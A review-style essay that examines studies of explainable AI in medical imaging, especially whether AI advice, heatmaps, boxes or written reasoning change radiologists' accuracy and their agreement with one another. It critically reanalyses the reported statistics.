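XAI-MeD, which Urooj, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *XAI-MeD*, introduced in January 2026, starts with rules that experts have written. Instead of true or false, each condition gets a degree of satisfaction, s, and a weight, w, for its importance. The support for a diagnosis is the weighted sum:

support = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

On the imagined film, a right hilum just past the cut-off would then support effusion only slightly more than one just short of it. Borderline signs would therefore be less decisive, although two radiologists could still disagree about the weights.

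XAI-MeD combines these rules with a neural network and gives the result to GPT-4, which writes the explanation. The researchers tested it on retinal photographs and on brain scans from people with epilepsy, but not on chest X-rays. It located where seizures began with 84.6% accuracy, compared with 46.1% for the neural network alone and 75.0% for an earlier system based on expert knowledge. The rules clearly improved the diagnosis, but there is much less evidence that the explanations are sound. Urooj and colleagues report that medical experts verified the text, but not how many there were or whether they agreed. A language model can also leave out one of a rule's conditions or add a plausible one, so a reader would need to see the rules to check the explanation.

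### What clinicians do with concepts

No published study appears to have measured whether radiologists agree with one another more often after seeing extracted rules or clinical concepts. The experts who worked with Ngan, Rafferty and Urooj reviewed the programs' output but did not diagnose films both with and without it.

In *Symbols and Neurons*, a systematic review from July 2026, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano cover 273 studies that combined deep learning with rules, concepts or other symbolic explanations. They describe studies with human participants as scarce, and they warn against assuming that readable explanations help. They cite experiments with 3,800 people in which those who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Rules that summarise a whole network can also miss what it does in unusual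 cases, which may include those where radiologists most need a second opinion.

The nearest experiment with medical experts involved skin disease. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (December 2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues asked 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten images each. Every image showed either a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a seborrhoeic keratosis, which is harmless. A concept model gave its diagnosis and scores for 22 signs, such as "plaque" and "scale". The clinicians could correct any score with a slider, and the model immediately updated its diagnosis. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

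Seven of the 12 clinicians made corrections, on 32 of the 120 readings. Their final diagnosis matched one of the model's diagnoses, from before or after the corrections, on 78.1% of these readings, compared with 81.8% of the readings without corrections. One more match among the 32 would have nearly closed this gap, raising the lower figure to 81.3%. Accuracy was also almost the same, at 78.6% for clinicians who made corrections and 78.0% for those who did not.

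Furby and colleagues report a statistically significant effect (p = 0.03), which they interpret as evidence that corrections helped clinicians avoid trusting the model too much. The p-value fits a different comparison, between the clinicians' answers and the model's original diagnosis. These matched on 65.6% of the readings with corrections and 81.8% of those without. The model was right on 70% of the images, so the agreement rate with corrections was closer to the model's accuracy. But the clinicians chose when to make corrections, and they probably did so more often when they already doubted the diagnosis. In that case, the doubt would explain the lower agreement even if the sliders had no effect.

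Only 14 of the 93 corrections changed the model's diagnosis. The corrections generally made the list of signs more accurate, but did not make the diagnoses more accurate overall. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the clinicians weighted the signs differently. This resembles the dispute between the two radiologists who agree about a hazy hilum but not about what it implies. Correcting the signs can't settle a disagreement about the rule that connects them to the diagnosis.

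All the clinicians saw concepts, so the experiment can't show what the concepts added to the model's advice. A parallel experiment with 104 people playing blackjack did include players who saw only the recommended move. Those who also saw concepts, such as the total value of their cards, followed the advice more often and made better moves. With the more accurate model, 91.0% of their moves were correct, compared with 84.6% for players without concepts. When players corrected the concepts, their agreement with the model rose from 77.1% to 86.7%, whereas agreement fell among the clinicians. However, the rules of blackjack determine the best move once the cards are known, while doctors can agree on every sign in an image and still reasonably differ about the diagnosis.

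Furby and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the model, which is weak evidence of how often they agreed with one another. Two clinicians who each agree with the model on eight out of ten images could agree with each other on all ten if they reject the same two diagnoses, or on only six if they reject different ones.

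## Studies that measured agreement with and without AI

Researchers who test AI explanations on clinicians rarely check whether the clinicians agree more with one another. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková et al., 2025) covers 82 studies in which people evaluated such explanations. Thirty-three of them measured understanding and about 30 measured trust, but only nine measured agreement between users. Three of the nine involved medical images, on spleen injuries, breast imaging and childhood pneumonia. Many of the 82 studies were also small, with 16 participants or fewer in 21 of the 41 that were purely quantitative.

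The review did not include the VinDr-CXR reader study, which tests most directly whether explainable AI makes experienced radiologists agree more about chest X-rays.

### Six radiologists in Hanoi

Pham and colleagues recruited three radiologists from Hospital 108 and three from Hanoi Medical University Hospital, with 10 to 22 years' experience. Each group read 200 X-rays taken at its own hospital between March and June 2021. The researchers sampled the X-rays to match each hospital's usual mix, so the set was closer to ordinary work than one with extra abnormal X-rays.

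The radiologists first read the films without the AI. In a second session they saw the AI's findings listed beside each film, with boxes marking their locations, and could add findings to their own reading or remove them. They had no patient histories or earlier reports in either session. The table shows Fleiss' kappa for some of the 19 labels they used.

| Label | Hospital 108, alone | Hospital 108, with AI | University Hospital, alone | University Hospital, with AI |
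|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.626 | 0.709 | 0.383 | 0.403 |
| Lung tumour | 0.552 | 0.524 | 0.616 | 0.652 |
| Nodule or mass | 0.541 | 0.592 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.760 | 0.807 | 0.547 | 0.547 |
| Consolidation | 0.388 | 0.320 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| Lung opacity | 0.072 | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.106 |
| Aortic enlargement (a widened main artery) | 0.625 | 0.650 | 0.207 | 0.340 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.000 | 0.855 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
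| Mean of all 19 labels | 0.529 | 0.545 | 0.404 | 0.418 |

At Hospital 108, kappa rose for 14 labels and fell for five. At the University Hospital, it rose for eight, fell for six and stayed the same for five.

At Hospital 108, mean kappa rose by 0.016 from 0.529, which Pham and colleagues report both as 1.6% (the absolute rise) and as 3.0% (the rise relative to the starting value). At the University Hospital it rose by 0.014, and the 1.5% in the paper's abstract is the average absolute rise across the two hospitals. A short version of the paper, *Evaluating the Impact of an Explainable Machine Learning System on Interobserver Agreement* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), gives 3.0% and 1.5% without explaining that the first is relative and the second is absolute.

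Neither percentage is the share of answers on which the radiologists came to agree. Each hospital had three pairs of readers, 200 films and 19 labels, which gives 11,400 pairs of answers to compare. The paper's tables imply that the number of matching pairs rose by 12 at Hospital 108 and fell by four at the University Hospital. Raw agreement stayed at about 90% at both.

Kappa could rise at the University Hospital despite the fall in matches because it also depends on how often readers report a finding. Aortic enlargement accounts for about half of the rise in that hospital's mean kappa. The radiologists matched on two fewer of the 600 comparisons for this finding, but they reported it more often with the AI, which lowered the agreement expected by chance. They more often agreed that a film showed an enlarged aorta, but disagreed about as often as before.

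### Was the improvement significant?

Pham and colleagues call the improvement significant and state in a caption that all the differences were statistically significant, but they describe no test comparing the two sessions in their methods section. The 95% confidence interval for the mean kappa at Hospital 108 was 0.453 to 0.605 without the AI and 0.465 to 0.625 with it. At the University Hospital it was 0.329 to 0.480 without the AI and 0.342 to 0.494 with it.

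The change could still be real despite such a large overlap, because the same radiologists read the same films twice, so much of the uncertainty affects both sessions equally. A suitable paired test would draw many random samples from the 200 films, recalculate both kappas for each sample, and measure how much their difference varied. The published intervals are a poor substitute for this test because nearly all those for individual labels extend 0.08 either side of the kappa, even for pneumothorax, which the Hospital 108 radiologists reported on only two or three films.

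The text about the University Hospital also contradicts the appendix. In the text, Cohen's kappas between pairs of radiologists range from 0.367 to 0.483 in both sessions. In the appendix, the range for the session without the AI is 0.338 to 0.485. For agreement between the radiologists and the AI, the text repeats Hospital 108's figures, which rise from a range of 0.462 to 0.506 to a range of 0.524 to 0.546, but the appendix shows a smaller rise, from 0.330 to 0.459 without the AI's help to 0.350 to 0.479 with it. The Fleiss' kappas in the text match the appendix, so these errors don't affect the main result.

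### Moving towards the AI

The radiologists' agreement with the AI rose about twice as much as their agreement with each other. Averaged over all six radiologists, Cohen's kappa with the AI rose by 0.033.

In the first session, the second reader agreed with the AI on pneumonia more than the other two did, with a kappa of 0.735 compared with 0.688 and 0.566. In the second session, this reader's agreement with the AI did not change, but the other two agreed more with the AI and therefore also with the second reader. Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.626 to 0.709.

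For lung tumour, the second reader agreed least with the AI (kappa 0.329) and again did not change their readings. The other two changed theirs to agree more with the AI, and so agreed less with the second reader. Agreement between those two rose from 0.643 to 0.671, but Fleiss' kappa for all three fell from 0.552 to 0.524. The effect of the advice on group agreement therefore depended on which reader ignored it and on that reader's initial readings.

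Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) is the simplest example. The kappas imply that the AI reported it on five films, while all three radiologists initially reported it on the same two. After seeing the AI's findings, the first reader added a third film. This raised that reader's kappa with the AI from 0.565 to 0.745 and lowered the group's Fleiss' kappa from 1 to 0.855. If the third film did show a pneumothorax, the reader's diagnosis improved even though agreement among the radiologists fell. The study had no reference standard, so it is unknown whether the added diagnosis was correct.

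The same problem affects the rise in agreement on pneumonia. When Pham and colleagues tested the AI on 3,000 other films, it flagged 96% of those in which a panel of five radiologists had identified pneumonia, but also wrongly flagged 12% of those without it. Because pneumonia was uncommon, the panel had identified it in only about 41% of the films the AI flagged. If the AI used a similar cut-off in the reader study, some of the added agreement may have been on false alarms.

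The changes are also hard to attribute to the AI, because every radiologist read the films without it first and no comparison group reread them unaided. Rereading alone can change answers, as it did for the radiologist who regraded the COVID-19 films. But radiologists may also be reluctant to change an earlier answer, which would make the AI's effect look smaller than it is.

The boxes were both the advice and the explanation. They showed where the AI had found something, but gave no reasons for calling it pneumonia rather than, say, tuberculosis. The study had no advice-only arm in which radiologists saw the list of findings without boxes.

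The AI was also trained on 51,485 films taken at the same two hospitals and labelled by experienced radiologists, so it may have tended to read films the way the radiologists using it did. An AI trained elsewhere might have affected them differently. With only three readers at each hospital, one radiologist who was unusually reluctant or willing to follow the AI could change the result.

### Prostate scans and mammograms

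A more recent study of prostate scans also found almost no change in agreement, but it had a reference standard. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues (2026) asked two expert radiologists, two less experienced radiologists and two trainees to read magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of 100 patients. The readers gave each scan a PI-RADS score, a standard rating of suspicion from 1 to 5. They immediately reread the scan with commercial software that detected and classified suspicious areas. Biopsies, or follow-up for patients whose scans had looked normal, showed that 26 patients had clinically significant cancer.

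Agreement among the readers was almost the same without the AI (Fleiss' kappa 0.584) as with it (0.573). Overall accuracy also barely changed, from 0.86 without the AI to 0.87 with it (0.5 is guessing). The readers changed only 35 of their 600 scores. Fifteen changes turned a suspicious score into an unsuspicious one, and five of those patients had significant cancer. Eight went the other way, and only one of those patients had significant cancer. Of these 23 changes, 11 were correct and 12 were wrong.

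The readers also estimated the likelihood of significant cancer on a scale from 0 to 100. Agreement on this estimate, measured with a statistic that equals 1 when readers agree perfectly, rose slightly with the AI, from 0.756 to 0.779. The scores did not converge, which can happen in the simple model of advice even when the estimates do. Agreement about which scans to score 3, the uncertain middle category, was poor without the AI (0.186) and worse with it (0.133).

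Ponsiglione and colleagues contrast their result with that of an earlier study by Winkel and colleagues, who used the same AI platform. In that study, kappa for whether a scan had a PI-RADS score of at least 4 rose from 0.22 without AI to 0.36 with it. The results may differ because Winkel's readers had a break between sessions and had to judge each scan afresh. The two studies also used different versions of PI-RADS, and Winkel's readers had much more room to improve.

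*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 readers in Singapore on mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. The readers first interpreted the mammograms without AI. A month later, they began reading them again in a different order, with heatmaps and risk scores from an AI. The paper reports better agreement between readers with AI, but none of the increases in kappa was statistically significant.

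Accuracy improved with AI, mainly among trainees. The share of correct answers rose from 75.8% to 78.9% for junior trainees and from 76.1% to 80.4% for senior trainees. Consultants improved from 82.3% to 83.9%, which could be due to chance. The gap between consultants and senior trainees narrowed from 6.2 percentage points to 3.5, but the two groups could still make their errors on different mammograms.

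### Larger rises

The largest rise in agreement was in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), a study of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a condition that makes bones break easily. With the AI, agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 for whole examinations and from 0.53 to 0.66 for individual fractures. The two measures can differ because radiologists may agree that a child has a fracture but disagree about which bones are broken.

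In 86 instances, at least five of the radiologists contradicted the AI, and they were right in 76. Most of the AI's errors in these cases were missed fractures. This is good evidence that a majority of radiologists can resist bad advice, but it leaves out any instances in which most of them agreed with the AI when it was wrong. A full count would show how many radiologists followed the AI each time it was wrong.

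*Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* (2026) measured how well five clinicians detected hip fractures on children's X-rays with and without AI. Two were radiologists with 12 and 15 years' experience, one was a radiologist with two years' experience, and two were emergency physicians. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) rose from 0.49 to 0.61 with the AI. The average accuracy of the three less experienced clinicians rose from 0.735 to 0.818, while the two senior radiologists had already scored above 0.86 without help. Much of the rise in agreement may therefore have come from the less experienced clinicians catching up. That would be valuable in an emergency department, but the result provides little evidence about whether the AI can resolve disagreements between experts.

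The only other result for chest scans is much weaker. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) showed three radiologists 912 CT images, first without and then with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. The paper reports kappas of 0.88 to 0.91 but does not specify which session they come from. These values fit the first session. If the radiologists averaged 99.9% accuracy in the second, any two of them could disagree on at most 0.3% of images, and kappa would be above 0.99 if about half the images showed cancer.

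Agreement therefore probably rose, but the heatmaps may not have improved anyone's reasoning. The AI was about 99% accurate, so a radiologist who could infer its answer from the heatmap would be right almost every time by copying it. The radiologists also made so few errors to begin with that the test cannot show what would happen on difficult scans.

| Study | Readers and images | What the AI showed | Agreement, without and with AI | Accuracy, without and with AI |
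|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues, Hospital 108 | 3 radiologists, 200 chest X-rays | Findings and boxes | 0.529, 0.545 | Not measured |
| Pham and colleagues, University Hospital | 3 radiologists, 200 chest X-rays | Findings and boxes | 0.404, 0.418 | Not measured |
| Ponsiglione and colleagues | 6 readers, 100 prostate MRI scans | Suspicious areas and their classification | 0.584, 0.573 | 0.86, 0.87 |
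| Goh and colleagues | 17 readers, 500 women's mammograms | Heatmaps and risk scores | No significant rise | 82.3%, 83.9% (consultants) |
| *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* | 5 clinicians, children's hip X-rays | Fracture predictions | 0.49, 0.61 | 0.735, 0.818 (three less experienced clinicians) |
| Nady and colleagues | 3 radiologists, 912 CT images | Heatmaps | 0.88–0.91, session unclear | 96.7%, 99.9% |

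The rises in agreement in this table are not directly comparable. Deciding whether a hip is broken is a narrower question than choosing among 19 chest labels or five degrees of suspicion, and the sets of images contain different shares of abnormal cases. Still, the clearest rises came from fracture detection, where the AI can mark a fracture that a reader may have missed. The changes were small when experienced radiologists classified or graded findings. None of these figures separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's conclusion.

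### The same AI, different radiologists

Individual readers can respond very differently to an AI, and an average may not show this. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025) tested three radiologists on children's abdominal X-rays for intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Without the AI, the first radiologist correctly cleared 55% of the children who did not have it, compared with 87.2% and 89% for the other two. With the AI, the first radiologist's figure rose to 92.6%, and the average for all three was 93%.

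These figures show that agreement improved on X-rays of children without the condition. At first, the first and third radiologists must have disagreed on at least 34% of them, the difference between 89% and 55%. With the AI, the three radiologists' false-alarm rates added up to 21%, so no two could have disagreed on more than 21%.

But the radiologists did not get better at finding the condition. On average they detected 49.7% of cases without the AI and 47.6% with it, although the AI alone detected 81.7%. The second radiologist's detection rate fell to 40.8%. The AI seems to have led the first radiologist to drop many false alarms, but it does not seem to have led any of the three to report many of the cases they had missed. A single kappa would not show this difference, which matters because a missed blockage can be dangerous.

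Experience explains some of the variation between readers. In the prostate study, trainees made 19 of the 35 changes and the experts made seven. In the Hanoi study, however, all six radiologists had at least ten years' experience, and their kappa still rose by between 0.013 and 0.065 with the AI. The reader with the largest rise had 11 years' experience and the one with the smallest had 21, but six readers are too few to establish a pattern. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also found conflicting results about how experience affects performance with explainable AI.

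Wolczynski and colleagues argue that designers should plan for these differences. Advice can improve a decision only if it contradicts the expert's first answer, and resolving the contradiction takes time. They propose an AI that learns how a particular expert makes decisions and responds to advice, and that withholds advice unlikely to be worth the time. In simulations, this approach added more value than giving every expert the same advice.

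The evidence for this approach comes from simulated responses rather than radiologists at work. Two radiologists might receive different advice about the same film, or only one might receive any. This could increase agreement by making each of them more accurate, but it could also reduce agreement by removing the shared advice that tends to bring their answers together.

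## Experiments that separate the explanation from the advice

An experiment with ultrasound images shows why researchers need to test the advice without the explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days when they saw the AI's estimate and 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation. The estimate alone accounted for 7.8 of the 9.2 days of improvement, which researchers could not have known by comparing only the first and last figures.

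### Lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays

The largest such experiment with radiologists and chest X-rays took place online in early 2024. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, recruited 113 US radiologists with an average of 13.5 years' experience. Each radiologist looked at the same 50 films from the CheXpert collection, seven of which showed a lung lesion, and answered whether at least one lesion was visible.

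The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to two groups. Both groups saw an AI score for each film, from 0 (certainly a lesion) to 100 (certainly no lesion). They knew that a score below 90 meant the AI had flagged a possible lesion, and that the AI could be wrong. One group also saw a heatmap.

The main outcome was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lesion films and the share of clear films that a radiologist judged correctly. The figures for clear films below were calculated from the reported balanced accuracy and detection rate.

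| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Lesion films judged correctly | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Clear films judged correctly | 67.8% | 77.2% |
| Correct advice followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps reduced false alarms from about 14 to about 10 per radiologist, out of 43 clear films, but did not help radiologists find more lesions. Senoner and colleagues suggest that detection was equal because missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary CT scan, so radiologists in both groups were cautious.

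Radiologists with heatmaps were also less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This is what we would expect if heatmaps increased trust in the AI, but the evidence is weak. The AI missed two of the seven lesions, and its balanced accuracy of 82.2% implies that it wrongly flagged three clear films, so it was wrong on only five films. The average radiologist overruled it on 2.9 of these without heatmaps and 2.5 with them, and the researchers give no significance test for this difference.

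In a parallel experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. Heatmaps made them more likely to follow correct advice (98.6% compared with 93.5%) and to overrule wrong advice (96.9% compared with 86.4%). The workers had a picture of a faultless board beside each image, so they could check a highlighted spot for a missing component. A radiologist looking at a highlighted shadow still has to decide whether it is a lesion or a blood vessel crossing a rib. The contrast fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can use them to check the answer.

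The experiment differed from ordinary practice in that radiologists spent about ten seconds on each film and lesions were more common than in a clinic. No group worked without the AI, so the results can't show whether the score helped. The AI was correct on 90% of the films, compared with about 71% for the average radiologist in the score-only group and 79% in the heatmap group. Radiologists could therefore have got more films right by copying the AI, but they would have missed two of the seven lesions.

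### A rough estimate of agreement

Senoner and colleagues did not measure whether the radiologists agreed with one another, but the rates at which they followed the advice allow a rough estimate. On a yes-or-no question, two readers give the same answer if they both follow the advice or both overrule it. If each follows it with probability q, independently of the other, then:

probability of the same answer = q² + (1 − q)²

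| | Followed, score only | Same answer, score only | Followed, with heatmap | Same answer, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 72.4% | 0.60 | 82.1% | 0.71 |
| Advice wrong | 42.3% | 0.51 | 49.2% | 0.50 |

Heatmaps would therefore have increased agreement when the AI was right and left it almost unchanged when the AI was wrong. Across all 50 films, the probability that two radiologists gave the same answer would have risen from 0.59 to 0.69.

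The figures for wrong advice are less reassuring than they look, because about half of these radiologists followed the advice, and agreement is lowest at that point. If a more persuasive heatmap had led 80% of them to follow the wrong advice, agreement would have risen to 0.68, mostly on the wrong answer.

The estimate assumes that every reader is equally likely to follow the advice on every film and that readers decide independently, but some films are easier than others. If all the radiologists had followed correct advice on the same 72.4% of films and rejected it on the rest, they would have had the same average following rate but agreed every time. Real agreement was therefore probably higher than estimated in both groups, and the heatmaps' effect on agreement could have been larger or smaller.

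Grouping the films by whether they showed a lesion, instead of by whether the AI was right, gives a similar result. Agreement rises from 0.60 to 0.67, and kappa from 0.17 to 0.25. Both kappas are very low, partly because this calculation also doesn't account for differences in difficulty between films of the same kind.

### Marking the place when the advice is right

Specialists may have less to gain from an explanation than other doctors. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, analysed the answers of 222 physicians. Nearly half were radiologists, and the others worked in internal or emergency medicine. For each case, the physicians read a short patient history, looked at a chest X-ray and received a correct description and diagnosis. Some X-rays had an annotation marking where the abnormality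 was.

The analysis covers six of the eight cases the physicians reviewed. It excludes a normal film with nothing to mark and a case that had lost its annotations to a technical fault.

Annotations improved the accuracy of the non-radiologists by 5.66% (p = 0.042) and that of the radiologists by 3.41% (p = 0.120). Only the first result is statistically significant. The statistical model did not include a test of the difference between the groups, so these results do not establish that annotations helped non-radiologists more. With annotations, the non-radiologists did about as well as the radiologists, so the annotations seem to have narrowed the gap in accuracy.

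On the most difficult film, annotations seemed to help the radiologists considerably too. The radiologists may have gained little overall because they had little room to improve on the other films.

The researchers also varied whether the advice appeared to come from an AI or an experienced radiologist. Annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 when the advice was labeled as a radiologist's. Based on the statistical model, they multiplied the odds by only about 1.3 when it was labeled as an AI's, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.139).

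Because all the advice was correct, a physician who accepted every diagnosis without looking at the film would have scored 100%. The experiment can't show whether annotations would also have made wrong advice more convincing.

### Boxes and typical examples

In a 2022 US experiment, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right on six and wrong on two. Most of the physicians were still in training. Some saw a local explanation, a box around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a global explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested disease to compare with the patient's. Three radiologists had made all the explanations by hand, so the explanations showed what an expert would point to rather than how a program had reached its diagnosis.

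| | Box | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Accuracy on all readings | 75.7% | 70.7% |

Boxes had a statistically significant advantage when the advice was right. When it was wrong, they had a small disadvantage that was not statistically significant, though the experiment had fewer of these readings, which made an effect harder to detect.

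The researchers measured trust by how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the AI's. Boxes increased this trust whether the advice was right or wrong. But physicians who saw boxes did not rate the advice as significantly more useful or feel significantly more confident in their diagnoses, so asking them which explanation they preferred would not have revealed the effect.

The benefit of boxes over typical examples also depended on the AI's stated confidence. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with boxes only if the stated confidence was low, while the other physicians did better with them only if it was high. This may be because radiologists were sceptical of low-confidence advice that was shown with only a similar picture, while the others found high-confidence advice with a box especially persuasive.

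Neither explanation protected physicians much from wrong advice. When the AI mistook a rib fracture for a lung nodule, only 8 of 58 physicians gave the right diagnosis. The experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it is unclear whether the boxes helped or the typical examples distracted physicians from advice they would otherwise have followed.

### Written reasoning

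Language models can also generate written explanations for their advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The advice came from GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

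The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | +5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for its first choice | +2.5 points |
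| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). But GPT-4 diagnosed one more of the 20 cases correctly when it wrote out its reasoning. That extra correct diagnosis could account for up to five points of the difference, even if the reasoning persuaded no one.

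Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage. Reasoning still performed better in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they compared only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the difference was no longer significant. They note that this comparison drops cases where the AI's help may have mattered most.

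The researchers conclude that GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists judge whether to believe it, but how often radiologists followed its diagnoses offers little support for this. They followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when shown the reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time without it. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 94.0% of the time if the reasoning contained errors and 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was also right. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, errors in it should have made them more hesitant.

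The list of five diagnoses had a worse effect. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer in 63% to 80% of readings. This counts against the idea that showing alternatives encourages people to question the AI. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, so readers stop considering other possibilities. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong on seven cases in this format, compared with five when it gave only a diagnosis and four when it included reasoning, so the groups did not face the same errors.

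### Help for some clinicians, harm for others

Individual results in the ultrasound experiment varied widely around the average improvement. Nine of the ten clinicians were sonographers and one was a doctor training in obstetrics. They normally estimate fetal age by measuring structures such as the head, but here they had to judge it by eye from 65 images, which none had been trained to do.

The AI compared parts of each image with parts of its training images and gave a two-week age range. Its explanations showed the matching parts, with heatmaps. On its own, the AI had an average error of 9.4 days.

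Adding explanations to the AI's estimates reduced the error for six clinicians and increased it for four. The changes ranged from 7.1 days more accurate to 4.6 days less accurate. One clinician who improved by 7.1 days agreed with the AI on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them. Another clinician's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their estimates became 4.4 days less accurate. This clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its estimates.

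Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. The clinicians who later said the explanations had helped were generally those who had improved, so they seem to have had some sense of the explanations' effect.

Nicolson and colleagues reported how much the clinicians' accuracy varied, but not how closely their estimates matched. The standard deviation of the ten clinicians' average errors rose from 4.3 days without AI to 6.6 with the AI's estimates, probably because some clinicians relied on those estimates much more than others. It fell to 4.2 when they also saw explanations. The average weight they gave the advice, like w in the simple model of advice, rose only slightly with explanations, from 0.65 to 0.71, while its standard deviation fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Explanations may therefore have made the clinicians' responses to the AI more alike overall, even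 though they pushed some clinicians in opposite directions. With only ten people, these changes could easily be due to chance.

Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, at least a day apart, so practice could have contributed to the later results. The researchers compared the stages as if different people had taken part in each. A paired test on the ten individual changes is more suitable and gives a p-value of about 0.35, so the average benefit of the explanations is still not significant.

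### Rejecting good advice about brain scans

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) reports on a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The trial's design and sample match those in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), which appears to be an earlier account of the same experiment.

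In 2023, 50 radiologists and 75 novices (other physicians and medical trainees) looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with only the AI's answer, and with the answer and annotations on the scan. The AI was wrong on 20% of scans. Because the study compared each participant's readings across the three sessions, differences in skill between groups can't explain the results.

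According to Yesil, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with correct, annotated advice as without AI. A reader who was right 80% of the time unaided would then be right about 88% of the time. But this figure combines the effects of the advice and the annotations. More relevantly, Gaube and colleagues report in the earlier account that annotations made readers less likely to reject correct advice, and improved performance particularly on difficult scans with bleeding. They do not give the size of these effects in their abstract.

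Rejecting correct advice did more harm overall than accepting wrong advice. This is partly because an AI that is right on 40 scans and wrong on 10 gives readers four times as many opportunities to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice. The lung lesion experiment had the same pattern. Without heatmaps, the average radiologist rejected correct advice on about 12 films and accepted wrong advice on 2. With heatmaps, the average radiologist rejected correct advice on about 8 and accepted wrong advice on about 2.5.

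*Calibrating Reliance* found the same imbalance among more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, from knee MRI to endoscopy. After giving their own answer and then seeing the AI's, they ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice, and ignoring good advice hurt their performance more.

The 2022 experiment with boxes had the opposite result. Physicians who saw boxes made 42 wrong diagnoses after correct advice and 146 after wrong advice, even though correct advice was three times as common. Many of the physicians were trainees, and the instructions said the AI performed about as well as experts. The software also filled in the AI's diagnosis, which they could accept, change or reject, so agreeing was the easiest choice.

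### Why the results differ

The table shows what explanations added to the same kind of advice in the four experiments that reported a figure for this.

| Experiment | Readers | Explanation | AI's errors | Change from adding the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues | 113 radiologists | Heatmap | 10% of films | 4.7 points higher balanced accuracy |
| Gaube and colleagues, chest X-rays | 222 physicians | Marked region | None | 3.41% higher accuracy for radiologists, 5.66% for others |
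| Spitzer and colleagues | 47 radiologists in the two groups compared | Written reasoning | 20% of cases with reasoning, 25% without | 7.2 points higher accuracy, not significant on matched cases |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 clinicians | Similar images with heatmaps | Average error of 9.4 days | 1.4 days less error, not significant |

The effect of explanations depends partly on expertise. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports on Xuhai Xu and colleagues' experiment with skin images. Every kind of explanation made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI, and written explanations increased their confidence even when the AI was wrong. Clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice and were most accurate when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation.

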